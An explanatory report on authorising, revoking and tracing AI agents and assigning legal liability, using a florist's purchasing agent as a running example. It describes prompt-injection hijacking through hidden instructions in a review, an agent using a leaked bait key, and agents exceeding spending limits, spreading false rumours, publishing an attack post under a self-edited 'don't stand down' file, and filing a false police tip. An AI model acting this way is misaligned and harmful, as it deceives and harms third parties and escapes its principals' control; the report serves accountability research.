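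The delivery sub-agent must also stop working on the wedding. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the risk that a shared agent could otherwise finish revoked work under somebody else's permission. Under the paper's protocol, work can continue only after an explicit switch to a permission that covers it without the revoked one.

A revocation has to reach the gateways that control an agent's access to tools, so confirmation that the message was received is weak evidence that the revocation has worked. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers confirmed and stored the message, but the researchers had blocked one from passing it on. Its four gateways kept using the old permission, and 112 of 225 calls still took effect. This is not a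 typical failure rate, because the researchers chose which gateways to cut off. They count a revocation as complete only after every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the change and separate monitoring has found no further effects during a set period.

Permissions that need constant renewal provide a backup when a revocation message doesn't arrive. Suppose each sub-agent's permission lapses after a minute unless agent 12 renews it, and agent 12 can't renew it after losing its own. A sub-agent that misses the message then keeps its permission for only about a minute longer.

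### What revocation leaves running

Revoking the credential doesn't stop the program. Agent 12 is still running on the software company's servers, and it can still order from a wholesaler that accepts ordinary emails. The florist has to ask the software company to shut the agent down.

Even that may not stop the agent's work. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that has already placed a job in another company's queue. Its operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit, but the queue still delivers the job. In their tests, late actions still went through when the researchers only cancelled the task or only revoked the authority at its source. Those actions were blocked once the service carrying them out also refused anything based on the revoked authority.

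The common agent standards don't guarantee that cancelled work will stop either. *Airlock* (2026) quotes A2A's warning about cancellation that "success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

A supervisor on the same machine as an agent can kill the agent's processes. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) reports an experiment in which 16 processes depended on one hardware key. After the researchers unplugged the key, the supervisor killed all 16, the first within 293 milliseconds. This works only if whoever controls the machine has installed the supervisor, and a fraudster running an agent at home has no reason to do so.

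Parakhin points out that cancelling an agent's credential won't make it forget, say, 50 customer records it has already read. An agent can also act on an instruction its owner has withdrawn if the instruction is still in its memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested two memory systems that continued to return revoked policies, one of them with its normal filter switched off. Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

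Revocation also does not bring back flowers that are already out for delivery. A short delay before an order becomes final would give a revocation time to arrive.

The florist may have to pay for orders that agent 12 places after the revocation. Blycha and colleagues explain that, at common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith and hasn't heard that the authority has ended. They cite an English case from 1879, *Drew v Nunn*, in which a man had to pay a trader who didn't know that the man's insanity had ended his agent's authority. The florist and the wholesaler could agree in advance that an entry in a shared register counts as notice. Whether it counts as notice to anyone outside that contract would depend on legislation.

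### Wrongful revocation

Automatic revocation could save the hour the florist took to read the receipt, but it can also cut off the wrong agent. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a fake credential as bait, and their system revoked any agent that used it. Three attacking agents lost access within a minute of receiving the bait. In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but tried the "leaked" bait key anyway, and it lost access too. Hardware can cause similar mistakes. In the supervisor experiments, 16 agents once started together and overwhelmed a genuine key, and all 16 halted.

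Some wrongful revocations are deliberate. Someone who steals the florist's phone could cancel every agent on the morning of the wedding. A competitor who can't forge the florist's signature could still send the identity provider false reports of fraud. If the provider believes them and revokes the florist's identity credential, all the shop's agents stop. Losing one delegation token is a much smaller problem, because the florist can sign another in a minute.

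To appeal, the florist would first have to learn who revoked what and why, through a channel that doesn't depend on the agent. The florist could use signed orders and receipts as evidence. Someone other than the person who made the decision should review it quickly, because a ruling next month would come too late for Friday's flowers. If the appeal succeeds, the provider has to restore the credential or issue a new one, and tell wholesalers that still have the old one on their lists.

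Blycha and colleagues would let contracts require notice and time to fix a problem before revocation takes effect. If stopping the agent completely would cause serious losses, they would narrow its permissions instead. Notice makes sense when a bill is unpaid, but a hijacked agent could send thousands of requests during the notice period. In that case, the provider could suspend orders immediately, leave price enquiries open, and review the decision within hours.

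If a provider has to pay for fraud it failed to stop but not for honest business it interrupted, it will tend to revoke credentials at the first suspicion.

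## Tracing an act and assigning liability

Revoking agent 12's credential stops new orders, but somebody still has to pay for the old ones. If the florist refuses, a wholesaler that goes to court has to show that agent 12 placed the order and was acting for the florist. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* treats these as separate links, one from the act to the agent and one from the agent to the principal, which a legal proceeding then joins.

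### From an order to the florist

The more often the agent has to identify itself, the better the wholesaler can prove the first link. If the agent proves its identity once per session, the wholesaler can show that agent 12 was connected on Thursday at noon, but may struggle to show that it asked for 900 euros' worth of lilies. If it proves its identity with every request, the wholesaler can tie agent 12 to that order. If it also signs every message, the wholesaler can show what the agent said while negotiating, such as whether it agreed to take day-old flowers.

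By the time a dispute reaches court, the software company may have changed its keys and the sub-agent may no longer exist. The wholesaler should therefore keep the signed order, the florist's token, any grants to sub-agents and the public key valid on the day of the order. It should also keep the result of its check on whether the florist had revoked the token. An independent timestamp also helps, because somebody who steals the key on Saturday could sign an order and backdate it to Thursday.

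If sub-agents share a key, as they can in the Chinese system, a signature is enough to bill the florist but doesn't show which sub-agent malfunctioned. Some acts, such as an agent posting a false review from a new account, leave no signature. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* concedes that such acts need conventional evidence, which could mean server logs, witnesses or bank records.

For the second link, the wholesaler reads the florist's name in the token or gets it from the identity provider, perhaps with a court order. A claim needs both links, so if 90% of disputes have a usable record of the act, and 90% of those records lead to a real principal, only 81% of disputes can be traced to a real principal.

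Even then, the florist can reply that a thief had the key. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, lets a party prove in any manner that an electronic record was a particular person's act, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A valid signature is strong evidence under this rule, but a court could still decide that the florist never approved the order.

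### Remedies without a name

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* compares four ways of holding agents accountable: transparency, reputation, prevention and attribution. It argues that only attribution has legal force when an agent commits fraud, injures someone or breaks a contract. With perfect transparency, the wholesaler could watch every step the agent took and still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation could help other wholesalers avoid the agent, but it wouldn't recover this wholesaler's losses. Prevention never stops every harm, and those it misses still need a remedy.

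The paper defines attribution as a reliable way to trace a harmful act to a definite legal principal, meaning one specific person rather than a likely match. The tracing can be done only through due process.

The argument is convincing for court judgments, because a court can't collect damages from somebody nobody can identify. But victims can sometimes recover their losses without knowing who caused them. A wholesaler that takes payment before shipping has little need to know the buyer's name. A marketplace could require a deposit from every agent and use it to compensate sellers. EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by drivers who were never found. All these arrangements depend on somebody setting money aside beforehand.

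Attribution may also fail to produce a remedy, although the paper's comparison describes it as sufficient for one. A wholesaler that sues a straw principal, such as the student with no savings, could win and collect nothing. Victims in the Chinese system can't look up the principal and have to trigger an official trace, which hardly seems worthwhile for a 280-euro order. The system's architect and staff of the institutions that run it co-wrote the paper, so they have an interest in its conclusion. However, the paper's argument rests on logic and doesn't need data from the system.

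### Contracts made by software

Once the wholesaler knows who the principal is, an unpaid order is usually the simplest kind of claim. UETA provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The term covers any program that acts without human review, so it includes AI agents as well as the simple ordering programs of 1999, when the model law was written. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

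Courts have already enforced contracts made by software on terms that surprised the people behind it. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about programs trading on a cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault cut the exchange off from outside prices, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, which ran the exchange, cancelled the trades. The court held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had no right to cancel them.

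Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake that B2C2 had exploited. To test this, the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, because the program only followed rules the programmer had written. That approach would be hard to apply to the florist's agent, since nobody wrote a rule telling it which flowers to buy.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Blycha and colleagues note that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply to most companies that use software to talk to customers.

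A principal can also owe money for an order it never permitted, if its own conduct led the other side to believe the agent had authority. Agency law calls this apparent authority, as distinct from actual authority, which the principal gave. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2011 US case, *Farm & Ranch Services v LT Farm & Ranch*, for the rule that outsiders generally needn't investigate an agent's authority unless something looks suspicious. These rules were made for human agents, so courts have to apply them to software by analogy.

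### Three outcomes for the florist

| What agent 12 did | What the records show | Who probably bears the loss at first | Who may have to reimburse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed its scope and bought lilies for 280 euros | A valid order within the limits | The florist | Nobody |
| Exceeded its scope and ordered lilies for 900 euros | A valid signature on an order above the limit | The wholesaler if it could see the limit, otherwise the florist | The software company, if the agent malfunctioned |
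| Bought old roses for 490 euros after a hijacking | A valid order within the limits | The florist, unless wholesaler B planted the instructions | Whoever planted them, or a company that failed to guard against them |

In the first case, the florist has to pay even if the couple has called off the wedding, because the florist gave the agent permission and the wholesaler filled the order as placed. Assigning liability here takes little more than identifying the florist as the person the agent acted for.

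In the second case, the outcome depends on what the wholesaler could see. If the agent presented a token with a limit of 500 euros, the wholesaler could see that the agent was not allowed to spend 900, and can hardly claim to have been misled. If the agent used the florist's ordinary login, and the florist had paid for similar orders before, the wholesaler has a good argument for apparent authority. If the florist keeps the lilies and sells them, the florist will probably have to pay for them either way.

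The case of the two sub-agents that each spent 300 euros is harder, because each wholesaler saw a valid grant. The florist would probably owe both wholesalers, but could then ask the software company why its agent had authorized 600 euros of spending.

In the hijacking case, every signature is valid. If wholesaler B planted the hidden instructions, the florist can argue that B obtained the contract by deception. In 2024, the United Nations adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Under one of its provisions, B couldn't rely on an order if the florist had no reason to expect it and B knew or should have known that.

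If a stranger hid the instructions in a customer review on B's website, B may be as innocent as the florist. The florist chose to use an agent and gave it authority to buy roses, so the florist would probably have to pay B. The stranger ought to reimburse the florist, but may be impossible to find. The florist could then only bring a claim against the software company for failing to protect its agent, or against B for failing to check its reviews.

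### Carelessness, and the comparison with employees

Suppose agent 12 tries to get a better price by falsely telling other florists that wholesaler C sells diseased plants. C loses 10,000 euros in sales. C has no contract with the florist, so it has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs between strangers.

One route to liability is negligence. Arbel and colleagues point out that, under US agency law, principals are liable for their own carelessness in selecting, supervising or controlling an agent. They cite *Ponticas v K.M.S. Investments* (1983), in which the owners of an apartment complex hired a manager with a violent criminal record and gave him a passkey. He used it to get into a tenant's apartment and attack her, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the owners' liability for negligent hiring. A florist who picked an AI agent known for making things up, and let it email anyone,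 would be in a similar position, but would have a good defence if they had chosen a reputable agent, restricted its contacts and read its receipts.

The florist could be liable even if nobody could have predicted this particular message. Blycha and colleagues write that the law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. In one of the cases they cite, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an unexpected explosion burned him. The House of Lords held that burns were foreseeable even though the explosion was not. Many public reports now describe agents exceeding their instructions, so principals will find it increasingly hard to say that they had no warning.

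Blycha and colleagues extend this to companies whose staff use agents without approval. In their view, directors ought to know that staff do this, so harm from an unapproved agent can be foreseeable even if the board has never heard of that agent.

C would have an easier case if a human employee had sent the message. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful. But in *Lisa M. v Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), California's Supreme Court held that a hospital wasn't liable under this rule for an employee's sexual assault, because the assault fell outside the scope of the job.

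The rule doesn't clearly extend to software. It passes an employee's liability on to the employer, but software isn't a person and has no liability to pass on. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts would also have to decide what counts as an agent's job, and whether an agent that spreads rumours to get cheaper lilies is still doing that job.

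A good argument for extending the rule anyway is that if the florist replaced a purchasing clerk with an agent, the florist would keep the benefits of the clerk's work while C would lose a claim it used to have. But the florist could train and watch the clerk, and may know very little about how the agent works. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. Until one does, C has to argue from general rules made for people and tools.

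### Dividing the blame

C now knows who the florist is but still has to ask who was at fault: the florist who used the agent, the software company that ran it, or the developer that trained the underlying model. The florist may have ignored a warning, the software company may have removed a filter on outgoing messages, and the developer may have known that the model tended to lie in negotiations.

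Suppose a court assigns 20% of the blame for C's 10,000-euro loss to the florist, 50% to the software company and 30% to the developer. Under joint and several liability, C can collect all 10,000 euros from any one of them, who then has to pursue the others for their shares. If each is liable only for its own share and the software company is bankrupt, C cannot recover that company's 5,000-euro share.

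The companies' contracts may shift the cost again. If the florist pays 20 euros a month for the agent and the software company's terms validly limit its liability to one year's fees, the florist can recover at most 240 euros from the software company. C never agreed to those terms, so they wouldn't normally reduce what C can claim.

Courts are only starting to consider the liability of the companies behind AI systems. In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the agent of the employers using its software. A software supplier might therefore be liable alongside its customers, but the judge didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated. Blycha and colleagues also cite the case that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after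 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. California knows whom to sue, and the dispute is about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

### Defective products

Some victims won't have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage. As Blycha and colleagues note, courts have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it keeps learning after release.

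A claimant rarely knows what went wrong inside an AI system, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If the technical details make proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The directive wouldn't help the wholesalers, however, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. A customer might have a claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but a company with an unpaid bill or lost sales wouldn't. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which could leave out some of the programs people run at home. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on negligence claims involving AI in 2025, so national law still governs those.

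Under the directive, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can seek compensation from the importer, the manufacturer's EU representative or, failing those, the company that handled storage and delivery. If the victim can't identify any of these, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Distributors therefore have a reason to know whom they buy from. A law on agents could similarly make hosting companies liable for any agent whose principal they couldn't name.

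### An unknown operator and a slow one

People attacked by an AI agent may be unable to find out who operates it, as happened to Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun*, a page named after the agent, dates the incident to 11 February 2026 and records that nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model. The operator later came forward, but anonymously. According to The Shamblog, the operator ran the agent on a separate virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did.

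If Shambaugh wanted to sue for defamation, he could file a case against an unnamed defendant and ask a US court to order GitHub to hand over its account records. Those records might contain only an email address and an IP address. Shambaugh found a few clues to where the operator lived but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

Knowing the operator's name would not have settled the question of fault. The operator denied ordering or reviewing the post and said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. After hearing about the negative reaction, the operator told the agent to "act more professional", then left it running for six days. The agent's personality file, which the agent could edit, included an instruction not to "stand down", and the operator claimed not to know when that line had appeared.

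Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written the post while pretending to be an AI. These are one victim's estimates, but each scenario would be a different legal case. An operator who ordered the post is responsible for it much as an author would be. An operator who wrote a combative personality file and then left the agent unsupervised might be negligent. If the agent rewrote its own file, a court would have to decide how closely the operator should have supervised the agent.

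The second case had a known operator. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a police website about unsolved murders (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*), where the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case.

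Anthropic reported the tip to the police on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, but called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Anthropic had developed the model, was running it and was using it for its own purposes, so blame did not have to be divided among a developer, an operator and a principal. The problem was that it took so long to notice. If the model had signed its request and the police website had checked signatures, the police could have called Anthropic the same day. Shambaugh, by contrast, knew about the attack almost immediately but had no one to contact about it.

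### Attaching the law to the agent

Existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the permission. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap". The gap also affects rights, such as who owns a valuable customer list that an agent produces.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is a proposal to enter each AI system in a register as a legal object linked to at least one identified person or company. It would also cryptographically tie the agent to a "smart legal instrument", a contract or set of rules that software can read. The software would check each action against this instrument before the action took effect. The instrument could also refer to laws and court decisions as they applied at that moment.

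For the florist, the instrument might state that the software company pays for any order above 500 euros and that wholesalers must accept cancellations within an hour. The wholesaler could read these terms before accepting the order, and the record of that check would show which rules applied, so the parties would have less to argue about in court.

A rule that the agent must act "reasonably" is harder to write in code than a rule about 500 euros. Blycha and colleagues list this drafting difficulty among AULA's limits, along with parties who stay outside the framework and common law liability that remains regardless of the instruments' terms. They also leave testing the design in practice as an open question. AULA would help most when companies that already know each other disagree about terms, and it would have done little for Shambaugh.

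### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to make the AI itself lose something when it causes harm. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and appear in court like any company, but AIs would run it. A public register would list its human owners.

Suppose the florist sets up an A-corp with 2,000 euros. The agent that manages it holds a private key and can give sub-agents narrower permissions. Whatever an AI does with the A-corp's credentials counts as an act of the A-corp, which can't defend itself by saying that a sub-agent exceeded its permissions. C would sue the A-corp and collect up to 2,000 euros, without having to ask whether spreading rumours was part of the agent's job.

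The message about C shows why Arbel and colleagues think that holding only humans liable isn't enough. If the florist had no practical way to stop the message, making the florist pay won't make the next careful florist safer. The agent knew what it was about to do and could have stopped without losing anything. An agent that can plan ahead should avoid acts that would cost its A-corp money.

They expect the same pressure to solve the problem of "thick" identity, or telling AI agents apart. A managing agent that gave its key to an AI with different goals would soon lose the money, so it would share control only with AIs whose goals matched its own. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt, and outsiders would not have to count the AIs in each one.

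The argument about deterrence omits that liability gives a principal a reason to use an agent less, or not to use it for risky work, even when the principal can't make it safer. Liability also compensates the victim. With limited liability, the florist risks only the 2,000 euros in the A-corp, and C bears the other 8,000.

Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can reach the owners' own money when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that owners remain liable for wrongs they order. But courts don't always reach the owners' money in such cases. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a man hit by a New York taxi sued the owner of ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that too little capital and insurance were not enough to make the owner personally liable. A principal could split a fleet of agents among A-corps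 in the same way. Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter rules, including unlimited liability, if experience shows a need for them.

Owners could also empty an A-corp by paying themselves its profits and closing it down. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They suggest that a sensible owner might prefer to let successful AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, but the florist may see no reason to pay a purchasing agent.

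Lynn LoPucki, a law professor whom Arbel and colleagues cite as an opponent, wants to ban companies run by algorithms. He thinks criminals would have the most use for these companies, and that the companies would move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues answer that large countries could control access to their markets and to computing power. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar, thinks agents depend too much on human guidance for legal personhood to be attractive. Arbel and colleagues say this view already feels dated, and agents have become much more independent since.

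They also respond to three more general objections. The first is that they treat AIs as if they were human. They reply that an AI doesn't have to be afraid of a fine, as long as it acts in ways that avoid one. The second is that an AI might behave well until it had enough money to do serious harm. They answer that courts could see and seize an A-corp's assets, whereas an AI without an A-corp would gather resources in secret. The third is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. They answer that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, which assumes that governments would still have the power to do so.

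### When the principal cannot pay

Neither a court judgment nor an A-corp helps C if there is no money to pay C. Liability insurance can provide that money. If one agent in 1,000 causes a loss of 50,000 euros each year, the average cost is 50 euros per agent a year, and an insurer would add something for its expenses and profit. The florist could afford that premium much more easily than a claim for 50,000 euros.

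Most countries require car owners to have such insurance, and in the EU a victim can claim directly from the driver's insurer. A similar rule for agents would let C collect even if the florist was bankrupt. An insurer would want to know who the florist was and what the agent could do, and it could charge less for an agent with a strict spending limit. Blycha and colleagues warn that making principals liable regardless of fault would discourage people from using agents if principals had no way to manage and insure the risk.

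In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from AI errors through a start-up called Armilla. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A business's general liability policy may therefore no longer cover its AI agents.

One reason for caution about insuring agents is that many can fail together. Car accidents mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many there will be. If a flaw in one popular model made 10,000 agents waste 500 euros each on the same afternoon, their insurer would owe 5 million euros at once.

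Insurance also works badly against deliberate wrongdoing, because policies usually exclude harm that the customer intended, and a fraudster is unlikely to buy one. A levy on every policy could pay for a fund that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraceable agents, as the motor funds do for victims of hit-and-run accidents. A small part of the florist's premium would then go to the fraudster's victims.

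## Whether a traceable principal deters misuse

Insurance pays for damage after it happens. Chan and colleagues hope that binding agents to people will also prevent some of it, because people have less reason to misuse an agent that others can trace to them. In one of their examples, an agent makes scam phone calls. If every call carried the identity of the person controlling the agent, investigators would know whom to look for, and the scammer would have more reason to fear being caught.

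### When misuse pays

Economists often treat crime as a gamble. Someone who cares only about money won't misuse an agent if

p × s × F > G

where G is the gain, p is the chance that somebody traces the act to that person, s is the chance of a sanction once they have, and F is the penalty that a court can actually collect.

Suppose a dishonest florist can gain 200 euros by having an agent order lilies and then denying the order. Wholesalers trace half of such orders, one traced case in five ends in a sanction, and the court can collect 5,000 euros. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 500 euros, so the florist would lose money on average by cheating.

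Binding mainly raises p, the probability that wholesalers can trace an order. If they could trace only one order in twenty, the expected loss from cheating would be 50 euros, less than the 200 euros gained. With the other figures unchanged, cheating stops being profitable once p exceeds 200 / (0.2 × 5,000), or 20%.

If the fraudster instead uses a straw principal who has only 500 euros, the expected loss falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 500 = 50 euros. Even if wholesalers traced every order, it would be only 100 euros, still less than the gain. Better tracing can't deter this fraud because the straw principal has too little money to lose. The loss also falls on the straw principal, so the fraudster has nothing to fear unless investigators find out who is behind the straw principal.

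Agents also make it easy to repeat a fraud. If fifty false orders bring in 10,000 euros and each has a 10% chance of leading to a sanction, the chance of at least one sanction is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. But if the court can find only 5,000 euros, the fraudster keeps the other half. Spending limits and fast revocation reduce the number of orders that go through before anyone notices.

Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. a 50% chance of losing 1,000 euros would therefore tend to deter people more than a 5% chance of losing 10,000, even though the expected loss is the same. This is encouraging for binding, provided that potential offenders know they can be traced.

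### The price of coming back

A wholesaler can refuse an offender's further orders without going to court. Such a ban costs the offender the profit on those orders or the price of returning under a new identity, whichever is lower.

If the wholesaler bans only an agent, its owner can start another copy for almost nothing, but if it bans the verified principal, the fraudster has to find somebody else to pass the identity check. If a student charges 200 euros to do this and wholesalers trace half of all false orders, the fraudster has to pay a new student after every two orders on average, which adds 100 euros to the cost of each order. The fraudster pays this cost, unlike the court's penalty.

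The wholesaler has to ban the student, not just the agent that placed the order. If one student's identity supports fifty agents and the wholesaler bans them one at a time, each ban costs the fraudster only 4 euros. Wholesalers also have to tell each other about bans, or the fraudster can use the same student's identity to defraud each of them.

An established florist has more to lose. Wholesalers may have given the shop discounts and 30 days to pay because of its record, and it would lose those terms if it started again under a new identity.

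### Why newcomers pay for other people's misconduct

Long before AI agents, people on the internet could drop a bad reputation by changing their names. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe a woman who won sympathy in an eating-disorder chat group with invented troubles. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group. After a similar deception in a group for parents of premature babies, members had to give a coordinator information showing that they were such parents. The suspicion put off some innocent newcomers.

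Friedman and Resnick used a mathematical model to find out whether a community could avoid this. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

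If players can't change their names, they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The whole community could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it because they will be better off later. A cheat who takes a new name is treated as a newcomer again, so it makes more sense to keep a good reputation under the old name.

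The average payoff per round then falls from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α)

If players stay for ten rounds on average, α, the share who leave each round, is 0.1, and the community loses about 5% of its potential payoff. If they stay for only four, it loses about 14%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Wholesalers who distrust every new agent are therefore responding sensibly to how easily identities can be replaced, even if most new agents are honest. The proof only covers α below 0.3, but the trend suggests that the loss would be larger for agents that exist for a single task.

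On eBay, dues could mean that a seller waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but sent them to established buyers at once. Among people who traded playing cards online, the newcomer had to send their card first and hope the other person would send one back. A wholesaler could similarly ask unknown agents to pay in advance.

An entry fee would also make it expensive to return, but it is hard to set when some people are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and rich players feel the loss of money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating once gains a player 1 extra point, so deterring the rich takes a fee of roughly 100. A poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points in total, so would stay away.

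Their preferred solution is a pseudonym that each person can get only once. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and issues one pseudonym per person for each "arena", such as a group of related support forums. Anyone may still use an ordinary pseudonym, but others will treat it with suspicion. A blind signature lets the intermediary issue the pseudonyms without knowing which one belongs to whom. It works like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so the signature appears on the letter inside. In the model, these one-per-person pseudonyms restore almost full cooperation without revealing anybody's name.

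Bans and penalties require different information. To enforce a ban, a flower market has to know whether a new principal is one it has already banned, but it doesn't have to know who the principal is. A court needs the principal's name to collect a penalty of 5,000 euros. Straw principals weaken both bans and penalties, because someone who doesn't plan to trade flowers can sell their only pseudonym as easily as their name.

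### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Sites usually checked a user's name and national identity number through a credit agency, but users could still post under a nickname. Lawmakers expected people to write more carefully if they knew that prosecutors or victims could find them, so the rule directly tested whether traceability deters misuse. It covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 users a day.

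Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared posts from the 60 days before and after the rule took effect. They searched for 34 swear words in two discussion forums, one on a web portal where people used nicknames and one on a newspaper's site that already displayed real names. They also looked at the same period in 2006, when there was no such rule. The table gives the share of posts that contained swearing.

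| Forum | Before, 2007 | After, 2007 | Before, 2006 | After, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | 5.16% | 3.71% | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names | 4.66% | 4.71% | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, swearing fell by 1.45 percentage points in 2007, after rising by 0.73 points in the same weeks of 2006. If it would otherwise have risen by the same amount again, the rule reduced it by about 2.2 points. Swearing hardly changed on the newspaper's forum, where the rule made little difference to how identifiable people were.

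The results for individuals are less encouraging. Of the people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the rule, 31.7% did so again in the month after it, compared with 30.2% in 2006. People who swore seem to have carried on much as before, so the overall fall may have come from changes in who was posting and how often. For frequent posters, Cho and Kim got opposite results when they counted posts and when they followed individuals.

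Most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up before the rule, and existing users didn't have to do anything new. Many people on the nickname forum were therefore just as traceable in June 2007 as in August. If the rule changed how they wrote, the publicity around it was probably part of the reason.

Before the general election of April 2012, the government had announced that it would drop the rule, and some news sites had already stopped checking identities. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, analysed 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites over two weeks. Contrary to lawmakers' hopes, swearing or abusive names appeared in 18.1% of comments on the sites that still verified identities, compared with 11.5% on the others.

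Only five of the 26 sites still verified identities, and their readers may have been angrier, so the comparison doesn't show that identity checks make people ruder. People who wrote ten or more comments produced almost half of the comments on the five sites, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. A gap of about six points remained after Cho and Kwon matched similar commenters, but matching can't remove differences that they didn't measure.

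They also found that 10.7% of comments from people who logged in with a social media account were abusive, compared with 17.0% from other users. People may worry more about what their friends can see than about what the police could find out. But people who plan to be abusive have a good reason not to log in with a personal profile, which could also explain the difference.

A study by South Korea's communications regulator found that malicious comments had fallen by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012 (*Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, 2012). The judges saw no evidence in the regulator's research that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly. They also noted that users were moving to foreign websites, which didn't have to check users' identities, and that the police could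 often trace people through their IP addresses anyway.

The court added that someone who posts under another person's name and number is just as hard to find as before. Such numbers were easy to get. In March 2010, police arrested a group that was trying to sell about 20 million of them, in a country of about 50 million people, according to *On the Guessability of Resident Registration Numbers in South Korea* (2013).

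### Registered SIM cards

More than 150 countries require people to identify themselves when they buy a prepaid SIM card, usually to help the police deal with fraud, extortion or terrorism. The evidence that this reduces crime is weak. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, wrote in 2016 that there was no empirical evidence of a direct reduction. Its members pay for the checks, so they have a reason to be sceptical.

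Mexico introduced SIM card registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after a review concluded that it had not helped prevent or prosecute the crimes it targeted. The Philippines began registering SIM cards at the end of 2022, but scam messages continued, and investigators told the Senate in 2023 that they had registered a card using a picture of a monkey.

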